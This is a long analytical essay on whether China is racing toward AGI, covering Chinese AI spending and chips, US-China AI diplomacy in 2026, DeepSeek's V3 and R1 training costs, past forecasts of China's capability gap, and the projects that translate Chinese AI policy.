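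Large companies are divided. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, calls AGI its ultimate goal and expects it to have more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He justified the goal commercially, arguing that AGI would create the largest industry on Earth because wages make up half of the world's economic output. But Robin Li of Baidu said that the best current systems were far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has backed away from building its own foundation models.

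Brookings acknowledges Liang and Wu as exceptions but concludes that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones and compete mainly on other things. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but the exceptions are important. DeepSeek made many Americans take Chinese AI seriously, and Alibaba has one of the country's largest budgets for AI infrastructure. Including the other three start-ups, a sizable share of China's leading model developers have said they want AGI.

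It is harder to judge how far to trust the founders' statements, because promising AGI may attract better engineers and more generous investors than promising a customer-service tool. Founders in California have the same incentive, but few people conclude from this that OpenAI has no interest in AGI. It seems fair to believe the Chinese founders about their ambitions and then ask whether anyone is giving them the resources to pursue them.

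### Money and chips

Claims about Chinese spending on AI have been badly wrong before. In the late 2010s some Americans said the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET tested this by using what was known about China's public research programmes to estimate how much of each went to AI. Less was known about military research, so they relied on rougher assumptions there. They estimated that total spending in 2018 was roughly $2 billion to $8 billion. They had only low to moderate confidence in that estimate, but more confidence that the true figure was not in the tens of billions.

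Part of the confusion came from the 2017 plan. It set a target of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, for the size of China's core AI industry in 2030, but some English-language accounts described this as planned government spending.

The CSET range is too old to describe current Chinese spending. Bank of America analysts forecast in mid-2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach as much as $98 billion that year, including about $56 billion from the government. On that forecast, "tens of billions" is now a reasonable description of state spending. But comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the growth, because Acharya and Arnold estimated spending on research and development, while the bank forecast investment in things such as data centres and equipment.

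The trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that the state-owned Bank of China announced for the AI industry in January 2025 is easy to misread in a similar way. The bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security, and officials from the main economic ministries attended the launch. But the five-year programme consists of equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, much of which companies will have to repay or pay for. It also covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft such as drones. As ChinaTalk's sceptic points out, state banks tend to avoid risky bets, and AGI research is extremely risky.

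Even if all of this money counted, American sums would be larger. The figures below are from ChinaTalk, except the last row, which is from Brookings.

| Spender | Period | US dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China programme | Five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI infrastructure | Three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion |
| Google | 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft | 2024 | $75.6 billion |
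| Amazon | 2024 | $77.8 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | Intended | $100 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | Announced for 2026 | $650 billion |

Alibaba's plan was the largest investment in AI infrastructure any private Chinese company had made, and exceeded Alibaba's total capital spending over the previous decade. Yet the four American companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Chinese start-ups faced a similar gap. When ChinaTalk made its comparison in 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, while no major Chinese start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion.

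This is the sceptics' best evidence, but they disagree about the cause. ChinaTalk's sceptic blames a lack of belief in AGI. By one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips were scattered among small data centres, many of them underused. Someone convinced that AGI was close would have tried to bring the chips together. Brookings puts more weight on necessity. American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their rivals' computing power, so they look for other ways to compete.

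Which explanation is right matters for policy. If Chinese investors and officials don't believe in AGI, the spending gap shows little appetite for a race. But if they lack chips, the gap shows only that export controls are working, and relaxing them might lead to a race.

China's restrictions on imports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, are some evidence that it is not sprinting to build AGI, though they are compatible with a long-term ambition to build it. China imposed them to protect its own chip industry after the US allowed sales. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. A government that expected AGI within two or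 three years would probably have bought every chip it could, whereas one that expected a contest lasting decades might well accept slower progress now in exchange for independence from American suppliers.

China is also spending heavily to make those chips. The third round of its state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, is worth $47 billion. But the country would need advanced chips for its phones, cars and weapons even if it had no interest in AGI, so the fund is weak evidence that AGI is the purpose.

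### What Chinese researchers are working on

Brookings says Chinese companies are racing in three areas: efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Efficiency means getting more from each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given piece of text. Another technique, quantisation, stores the numbers inside a model less precisely so that it needs less memory. To win users, companies give away models that anyone can download and adapt, then sell services around them. The physical products include robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones on which an AI assistant can operate other apps.

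The last two fit Beijing's industrial policy and need not be connected to AGI. Efficiency is more ambiguous, because a company needs efficient models if it wants cheap chatbots, or if it wants AGI and cannot buy enough chips. Technical papers on efficiency methods would look much the same in either case.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET, argues that many Chinese scientists doubt that large language models alone will lead to general AI, and that the state supports other routes, including AI modelled on the brain. Song-Chun Zhu is a prominent sceptic. If China is pursuing AGI through these other routes, the number of chips in its largest data centre is a poor measure of how serious its effort is.

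The sceptics can accept that this research exists and still doubt that it matters much. ChinaTalk's sceptic observes that many approaches to AI were once expected to produce general intelligence and failed. Governments also fund basic research on many technologies they don't expect soon. A few institutes working on brain-inspired AI would show that China wants to keep its options open. Showing that China is racing would also require evidence of urgency, such as a deadline or a sharp increase in funding.

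### Why people who read Chinese still disagree

Hannas and Chang work from Chinese documents, and so do ChinaTalk's contributors. One side's ignorance of the language therefore can't explain the dispute over the race, though not knowing Chinese could explain some of the mistakes about social credit and government spending.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Hannas and Chang ask whether China has AGI as a goal, and find that goal stated by Chinese scientists and in some official plans. ChinaTalk asks whether China is "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks within years rather than decades, and convinced enough to invest accordingly. It finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers think this. Both findings could be right, since China could easily have the goal without the urgency.

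They also look at different people. ChinaTalk sides with the sceptic overall, most firmly on government policy, but criticises the question for treating China as a single actor. Some founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results, and investors waver. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known investor, dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional", then said a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. A researcher who reads mostly interviews with founders will get a different impression of China from one who reads mostly State Council documents.

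The remaining disagreement is over how much to infer from the lack of a visible state project. Sceptics argue that a national AGI effort would be hard to hide because it would have to gather chips, engineers and electricity in a few places. People who worry about a race answer that Beijing has good reasons to keep such a project quiet. ChinaTalk says it would revise its view if the government or large investors centralised resources on a radical scale and also changed their public language about AGI. By its own account, the essay described the situation in early 2025. The later Brookings commentary found Chinese priorities much the same in 2026, though it did not set out to look for a hidden programme.

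The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* takes the sceptical view furthest. It contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence and calls the race story "powerful, yet misleading". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in the title of a 2025 paper. He worries that American talk of a race could start one, since Chinese leaders who see the United States rushing to build a decisive weapon may feel they have to follow. On this point the sceptics come closest to Aschenbrenner, who also expected Beijing to react once it took AGI seriously. But he wanted the United States to speed up in anticipation, while they want it to avoid provoking the reaction.

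### One dialogue with two names

The newest evidence about Beijing's intentions comes from diplomacy. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which give the talks different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council's English version, published a day later, called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The sentences announcing the talks are otherwise almost identical, and both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

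"Super intelligence" in this case is only Trump's preferred term for AI, which he introduced because he disliked the usual one. The difference in names is not evidence that Washington wanted to discuss machines far beyond human ability while Beijing was thinking of chatbots and factory robots. A Chinese analyst who cited the American name as proof of a government superintelligence project would be making the same kind of mistake as an American who cites the words *tongyong rengong zhineng* as proof of a national AGI programme.

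The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing's own statements don't support this. A Foreign Ministry spokesman later spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chinese negotiators may have accepted the term for American documents, but they evidently did not adopt it for their own.

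English-language coverage can also mislead readers about when the talks began. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that Chinese and US trade negotiators had just held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of talks in the United States, but Yeni Şafak still described the meeting planned for November as the "inaugural" one. Qin Yanling (秦, 2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, reported the ministry's announcement in Chinese before the White House published its account of the summit. The November meeting would be the officials' second discussion of AI, though the first since the leaders formally created the dialogue.

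The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that Washington expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement was not in any written statement from the talks.

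Xi called on China and the US to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is vaguer than Bessent's version, and broader because it isn't limited to military decisions. The statement makes it hard to argue that Xi thinks of AI only as a tool for industry. But he could worry about losing control of AI without believing that AGI is near, or while hoping that China will build it first.

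Beijing's willingness to talk is weak evidence about whether it is racing, because the dialogue so far commits neither government to slow down. Washington has joined the talks while saying openly that it intends to win, and Bessent insisted after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead. If the talks ever turned to limits on training or inspections of data centres, China's answers would be more informative, because a country racing to build AGI would have something to lose by agreeing.

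It is also unclear whether the November session took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. A few days later, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that the governments had settled on the 27th and that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the September session. Neither AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen summit nor VOA's article the following week mentions a new session.

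## DeepSeek and forecasts of Chinese AI capability

What the Chinese government wants from AI is a separate question from how far Chinese AI companies lag behind American ones. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, many people in Washington and on Wall Street decided that the gap was much smaller than they had thought. Some China specialists have since said that nobody should have been surprised. Several specialists had published estimates of the gap before the release, so readers can check whether expertise would have helped.

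### The release and the reaction

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also ran High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that funds the company. In late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a chatbot model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 works through a problem at length before it answers. Anyone could download either model.

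In DeepSeek's own tests, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against 79.2 per cent for o1. It did worse on a test of factual knowledge, with 30 per cent against 47. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Some outside confirmation came four days after the release, when R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

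Within two weeks DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 per cent. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called the release "AI's Sputnik moment". A Chinese company had come close to the best American models despite export controls on advanced chips, apparently for less than $6 million.

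DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier, in December, in its English-language technical report on V3. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice at the time.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It calculated the cost by multiplying the total hours the chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The first four rows below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the last from the R1 paper.

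| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| Further training for R1 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

According to the V3 report, the $5.576 million total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. The total is therefore what the final training run would have cost someone who rented the hardware and already knew exactly what to do.

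Working out how to train a model can take a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open American model, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example of a single dollar cost and adds that such figures leave out work such as the Olmo team's search for good settings. For one stage, the team tried four learning rates (how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of data), each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That comes to nearly 37,000 chip-hours, about seven times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final tuning. One such search uses little computing compared with the main run, but developers need many of them.

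*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an outside estimate of about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers and $944 million for the cost of operating them. High-Flyer also used some of these chips for trading.

The most serious misreading compared the cost of one Chinese training run with the entire budgets of American companies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. But DeepSeek had itself drawn his main distinction, between the cost of a training run and a research budget.

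V3 was still cheap compared with another single training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took, on a slightly better chip. The saving is large, but well short of the 50-to-one ratio repeated in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Amodei thought even the true saving was unexceptional. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly a factor of two behind the best American models. On that trend, V3 would have cost an eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier.

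The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible, although some people suspected the company had lied. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates $5.3 million for the main run, but it uses DeepSeek's own numbers, so it only confirms the arithmetic. Outsiders can check the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

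Readers could have avoided these mistakes without knowing Chinese if they had known how AI companies spend money or had finished the paragraph in which DeepSeek gave the figure.

### What Chinese sources had already shown

Liang had given two long interviews to Waves, a Chinese business publication. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he explained why a hedge fund had set up a company to build large models. The second appeared in July 2024, and ChinaTalk published an annotated English translation of it as *Deepseek*.

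The translation came out before the DeepSeek shock. Its introduction mentions the preview of R1 that DeepSeek released in November 2024 but not V3, and ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed the translation on 31 December. English-speaking readers therefore had at least 20 days' notice before R1's release, and Chinese readers had about six months.

The Chinese interviewer reported that High-Flyer had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and that an earlier model, V2, had started a price war in May 2024 because it cost about one-seventieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo. A new design had cut one of the model's main memory needs to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. Liang said that no one on the V2 team had returned from overseas, and that money had never been a problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ChinaTalk's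 introduction added a chip analyst's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. Anyone who had read this would have been less likely to believe that DeepSeek was a tiny company working on a $6 million budget.

Liang did not forecast R1 in the interview, though. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model design and training were weaker, and that their less efficient use of data doubled this again. He hoped to close this fourfold gap but did not say when.

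Some Americans had noticed DeepSeek without relying on translations. The interviewer quoted admiring comments on V2 from SemiAnalysis's chief analyst and from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars. DeepSeek published its technical papers in English, so people who followed the research could judge them directly. Amodei says Anthropic noticed V3 when it came out.

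China's leaders, who have far better access to Chinese sources, may also have underestimated the country's companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they "regained confidence" in China's AI capabilities after DeepSeek's rise, which implies that they had lost some before.

### What the specialists had predicted

In June 2023, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* argued in Foreign Affairs that China was far behind in AI. Three specialists wrote it: Helen Toner of CSET, who had spent a year in China studying its AI industry; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who publishes a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI; and Jenny Xiao. They were partly answering Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China advance faster.

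Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". Ding's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* put the Chinese equivalents of GPT-3, an earlier generation of model, about a year and a half to two years after the original.

Their examples supported this. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had drawn praise in Forbes and had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) as GPT-3. The three explained that the count meant little because WuDao combined the predictions of several models. Baidu had launched its ERNIE chatbot with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it struggled with simple arithmetic. The three also found that 17 of the Chinese language models they studied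 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.

They also expected politics to hinder Chinese AI development. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules would have required developers to verify the accuracy of all their training data.

Much of this has held up. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and Liang named the chip bans as his main problem. The warning about parameter counts was correct and still applies to V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek also did not overturn the larger argument that China was not about to overtake the United States if Congress regulated AI, because its models came close to American ones but did not pass them overall.

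"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" was wrong about the pace of Chinese progress. It told Americans not to be "haunted by the specter of an imminent Chinese surge" in language models, and the surge came about 18 months later. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The article allowed that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", so DeepSeek did not strictly refute it, but a legislator who had relied on it would have been badly surprised in January 2025.

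Forecasters probably also gave censorship too much weight. By early 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had approved 40 language models and AI applications, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. Companies could therefore meet the rules, though complying may still have been a burden. ChinaFile reported that users abroad have been willing to put up with the censorship. They can also download many of the models and modify them.

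Sihao Huang, who was born in Guangzhou, worked on semiconductor policy at RAND and had spent 2022–23 in Beijing studying industrial policy. In a mid-2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that four or five Chinese companies were close to matching GPT-4. He singled out DeepSeek's V2 as impressive engineering and thought the best open Chinese models were as good as open Western ones. He estimated that China was a year and a half to two years behind, counting from when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

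He then said that China was "not closing in on the US and UK very fast". Chinese companies had stockpiled enough chips to reach GPT-4's level, but he doubted they could get enough for the next generation. About six months later DeepSeek released V3, which Amodei judged close to American models seven to ten months older. The two estimates are roughly comparable, since both men were referring to when the American models were trained, and together they suggest the gap had shrunk by at least half a year.

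Huang had identified the right company and the chips that made its success possible, but he expected computing power to limit China sooner and more severely than it did. He also noted that the link between computing power and better models might not last, and that Chinese researchers might find another route, though he considered it a narrow one.

Others made similar misjudgements. In a comment on the Liang interview at ChinaTalk, a former guest on its podcast admitted having said in October 2023 that China would lag for a while, partly because of its regulations. But The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*, published while Joe Biden was still president, cited experts who already put leading Chinese models on a par with American ones.

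The strongest claim that expertise would have prevented the surprise came afterwards. The host of the Sinica Podcast, who once worked at Baidu, wrote *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* for the World Economic Forum in 2025. He argued that years of investment in education, computing and research had made rapid progress "all but inevitable". Those causes are real, but Toner, Ding and Huang knew about them and drew a different conclusion. He also gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, when DeepSeek had reported that figure for V3. The difference is small, since V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million, but the error shows that someone who knows China well can still misread a technical report.

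### The gap since DeepSeek

Later in 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind. Together with the earlier estimates, this suggests rapid progress, though each estimate relied on a different comparison.

| Date | Source | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 2–3 years | Opinions of Chinese researchers |
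| Mid-2024 | Huang, for 80,000 Hours | 1.5–2 years | Time since OpenAI trained GPT-4 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | 7–10 months | V3 against older American models |
| 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 months | Chinese generative models in general |

By 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models depended heavily on the task. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that a new model from Zhipu rivalled leading American systems, including Anthropic's Mythos, at cybersecurity tasks such as finding security bugs. UnHerd (2026) cautioned that this was one kind of test and that Chinese models still trailed in broader abilities such as working autonomously. Two weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then let anyone download it. According to Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the model caused a stir among investors and AI experts, so strong Chinese models still surprised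 people a year and a half after R1.

People inside Chinese AI companies have been more pessimistic. At a conference in Beijing, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. At the same conference, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be growing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers blamed the gap on a shortage of computing power, with American infrastructure ten to a hundred times larger. Zhang Chi, a researcher at ByteDance until 2026, told Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that he also thinks the gap is widening.

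These insiders can see problems that benchmark scores don't show. Huang warned in 2024 that companies can tune their models to particular tests, and that Baidu's claim to have matched GPT-4 on some of them was discredited once people used its chatbot. But Chinese researchers, who were also insiders, told Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023 that they were years behind, and DeepSeek caught up faster than they expected.

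## Projects that translate and explain Chinese AI policy

Jeffrey Ding, one of the three specialists who judged in 2023 that Chinese language models were years behind, has been translating Chinese writing on AI since 2018. He was a master's student at Oxford when GovAI, then a new research centre there, advertised for interns and listed "Chinese language expertise preferred" among the qualifications. Ding had moved from Shanghai to Iowa at age three and kept up his Chinese through weekend classes and a university degree, so he applied.

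Jeffrey Ding's job was to write a report on Chinese AI. He told McKinsey Global Institute in *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Ding translated parts of it and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails grew into a weekly newsletter, ChinAI.

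Every couple of months Ding summarises ten recent Chinese articles, and readers vote on which one he should translate in full. Everyone gets the same newsletter, but votes from paying subscribers count for more, and their subscriptions help pay contributors. The summaries alone can help readers judge whether American export controls still hold Chinese companies back. For example, in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from July 2026, Ding summarised an article reporting that the delivery company Meituan had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. He added that other outlets had wrongly said the same of the latest DeepSeek and Zhipu models.

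### What the other projects publish

CSET has its own translation team, which translates documents such as government plans and draft rules. Ben Murphy, who manages the team, previously spent 14 years at the CIA in jobs including linguist and analyst. The team's notes can be as helpful as the translations. For example, two footnotes in CSET's translation of the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* link to English versions of the broader government plans that the action plan carries out. CSET also translates documents for free on request for the US government, academic institutions and nonprofits, though it may decline.

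Murphy has compiled a public glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms, from scientific vocabulary to political rhetoric. According to CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), he is the glossary's sole creator and has the final say on every entry. This helps keep the translations consistent, but it also makes the glossary depend heavily on one person.

DigiChina, at Stanford University, started as an informal effort by people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese technology laws to non-specialists. Its editor, Graham Webster, said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that much of China's technology policy is public for anyone who reads Chinese, though he often heard people in Washington call it secret. DigiChina has translated many laws and regulations,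 but the recent work on its site is mostly commentary, such as an entry on how Chinese writers discuss AI agents.

Murphy's contribution to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) shows what a translator can notice. The new plan devotes a chapter to the "mainstay status" of companies in innovation, while the previous plan called for something similar only once. Murphy took the repetition as a tacit admission that discoveries made in state universities still weren't reaching Chinese companies, and that the problem was getting worse. Someone who read only the new plan could easily mistake the chapter for a sign of confidence.

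ChinaTalk publishes interviews, essays and some translations. Its *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* dates the outlet's translation of the Liang Wenfeng interview to November 2024, at least seven weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment study where Chinese policies come from. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) breaks the rules down into their terms and requirements and traces these back through state media, scholars and companies, a history that a translation of the final rules would not show. Sheehan found that the term "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in state media in 2017, during a party backlash against ByteDance's news apps. Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more innocuous term than "deepfakes", and regulators eventually adopted it.

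Concordia AI, based in Beijing, publishes a newsletter and regular reports on AI safety in China. It also convenes discussions of the subject there, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Because Concordia takes part in the debate it reports on, it probably has better access but also a stake in the outcome. Emmie Hine's China AI Bulletin covers Chinese AI governance, safety and development every two weeks.

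Several of these projects depend on a few foundations. The Ford Foundation is the main funder of DigiChina, which earlier had money from a Harvard and MIT initiative on AI ethics. Webster said that one Ford grant would "keep the lights on for two years". Ford and the Carnegie Corporation of New York also helped to start Interpret: China, a translation archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A change in Ford's priorities could therefore damage two important sources of translated documents. CSET started with money from Open Philanthropy.

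The work continues for now. Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* came out 12 times between early March and early June 2026. In March, DigiChina published its forum on the Five-Year Plan. The CSET translations listed in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) include the Chinese government's selection of 67 technologies to commercialise first.

### What Carnegie learned about China's AI safety association

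The Carnegie paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest shows how Chinese sources can inform a policy question. In late 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced AI models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks. In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it as China's counterpart to these institutes. Other governments then had to work out what kind of body they were dealing with.

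The English-language material on CnAISDA could easily mislead foreign readers. Its website appears to exist only in English, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, introduced the association in an English-language newspaper column. A British official who read these might have assumed that Beijing now had an agency to test Chinese models.

Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found that the association was a coalition of existing institutions and that its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the evidence could be understood without reading Chinese, such as the association's listed phone number and address, which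 were at Tsinghua University.

The association's Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the reversed order may emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. An attentive English reader could have found a hint of the difference in a slide that Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist, used at the United Nations in September 2024, which gave a close translation of the Chinese name.

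The document that CnAISDA shared in Paris also differs between its English and Chinese versions, both of which Singer and colleagues print. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The difference is substantial because a threshold in AI governance usually means a defined level of risk at which somebody has to act. The English version also says that countries want to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", where the Chinese includes AI development. Singer and colleagues quote the English wording on thresholds in their summary of the document, so even specialists who work from Chinese sources can pass on the stronger version.

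Chinese diplomatic texts often change in translation. In China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry compares passages from 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with the official English versions, and reports critical differences in a wide range of them. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because the Foreign Ministry's translators graduated from top universities and passed a strict selection process.

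A researcher who looked only at international agreements would also have undercounted the Chinese companies that had made safety promises. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI developers pledged to write safety frameworks that define unacceptable levels of risk. One Chinese company signed at the time and two more joined later. But 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance, though signing does not prove that they will keep them.

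The practical lesson for a foreign government was to treat CnAISDA as a point of contact and approach its member institutions about testing. Singapore had already worked with one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to find weaknesses in AI systems. Americans would find it harder to work with the academy because the US government had put it on the Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations.

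Singer and colleagues could not establish from the interviews which part of the government backed CnAISDA, though they thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Their suggestion that CnAISDA may be influencing Xi Jinping rests largely on the language of one speech, and Xi could have taken the ideas in it from many other advisers.

### Who employs China specialists

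AI governance organisations now have staff who do the kind of work Ding began as an intern. Oliver Guest, one of the three who wrote the Carnegie paper, is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He and Elmgren published a study of possible Chinese safety institutes there in October 2024, four months before CnAISDA's launch. Hine studies Chinese AI governance at the Safe AI Forum, according to her biography in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. She has a degree in computer science and Chinese and used to be a software engineer. Sihao Huang, who singled out DeepSeek in mid-2024, worked at RAND. Kristy Loke, who specialises in Chinese AI governance, is a fellow at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. She contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from Shanghai's annual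 AI conference.

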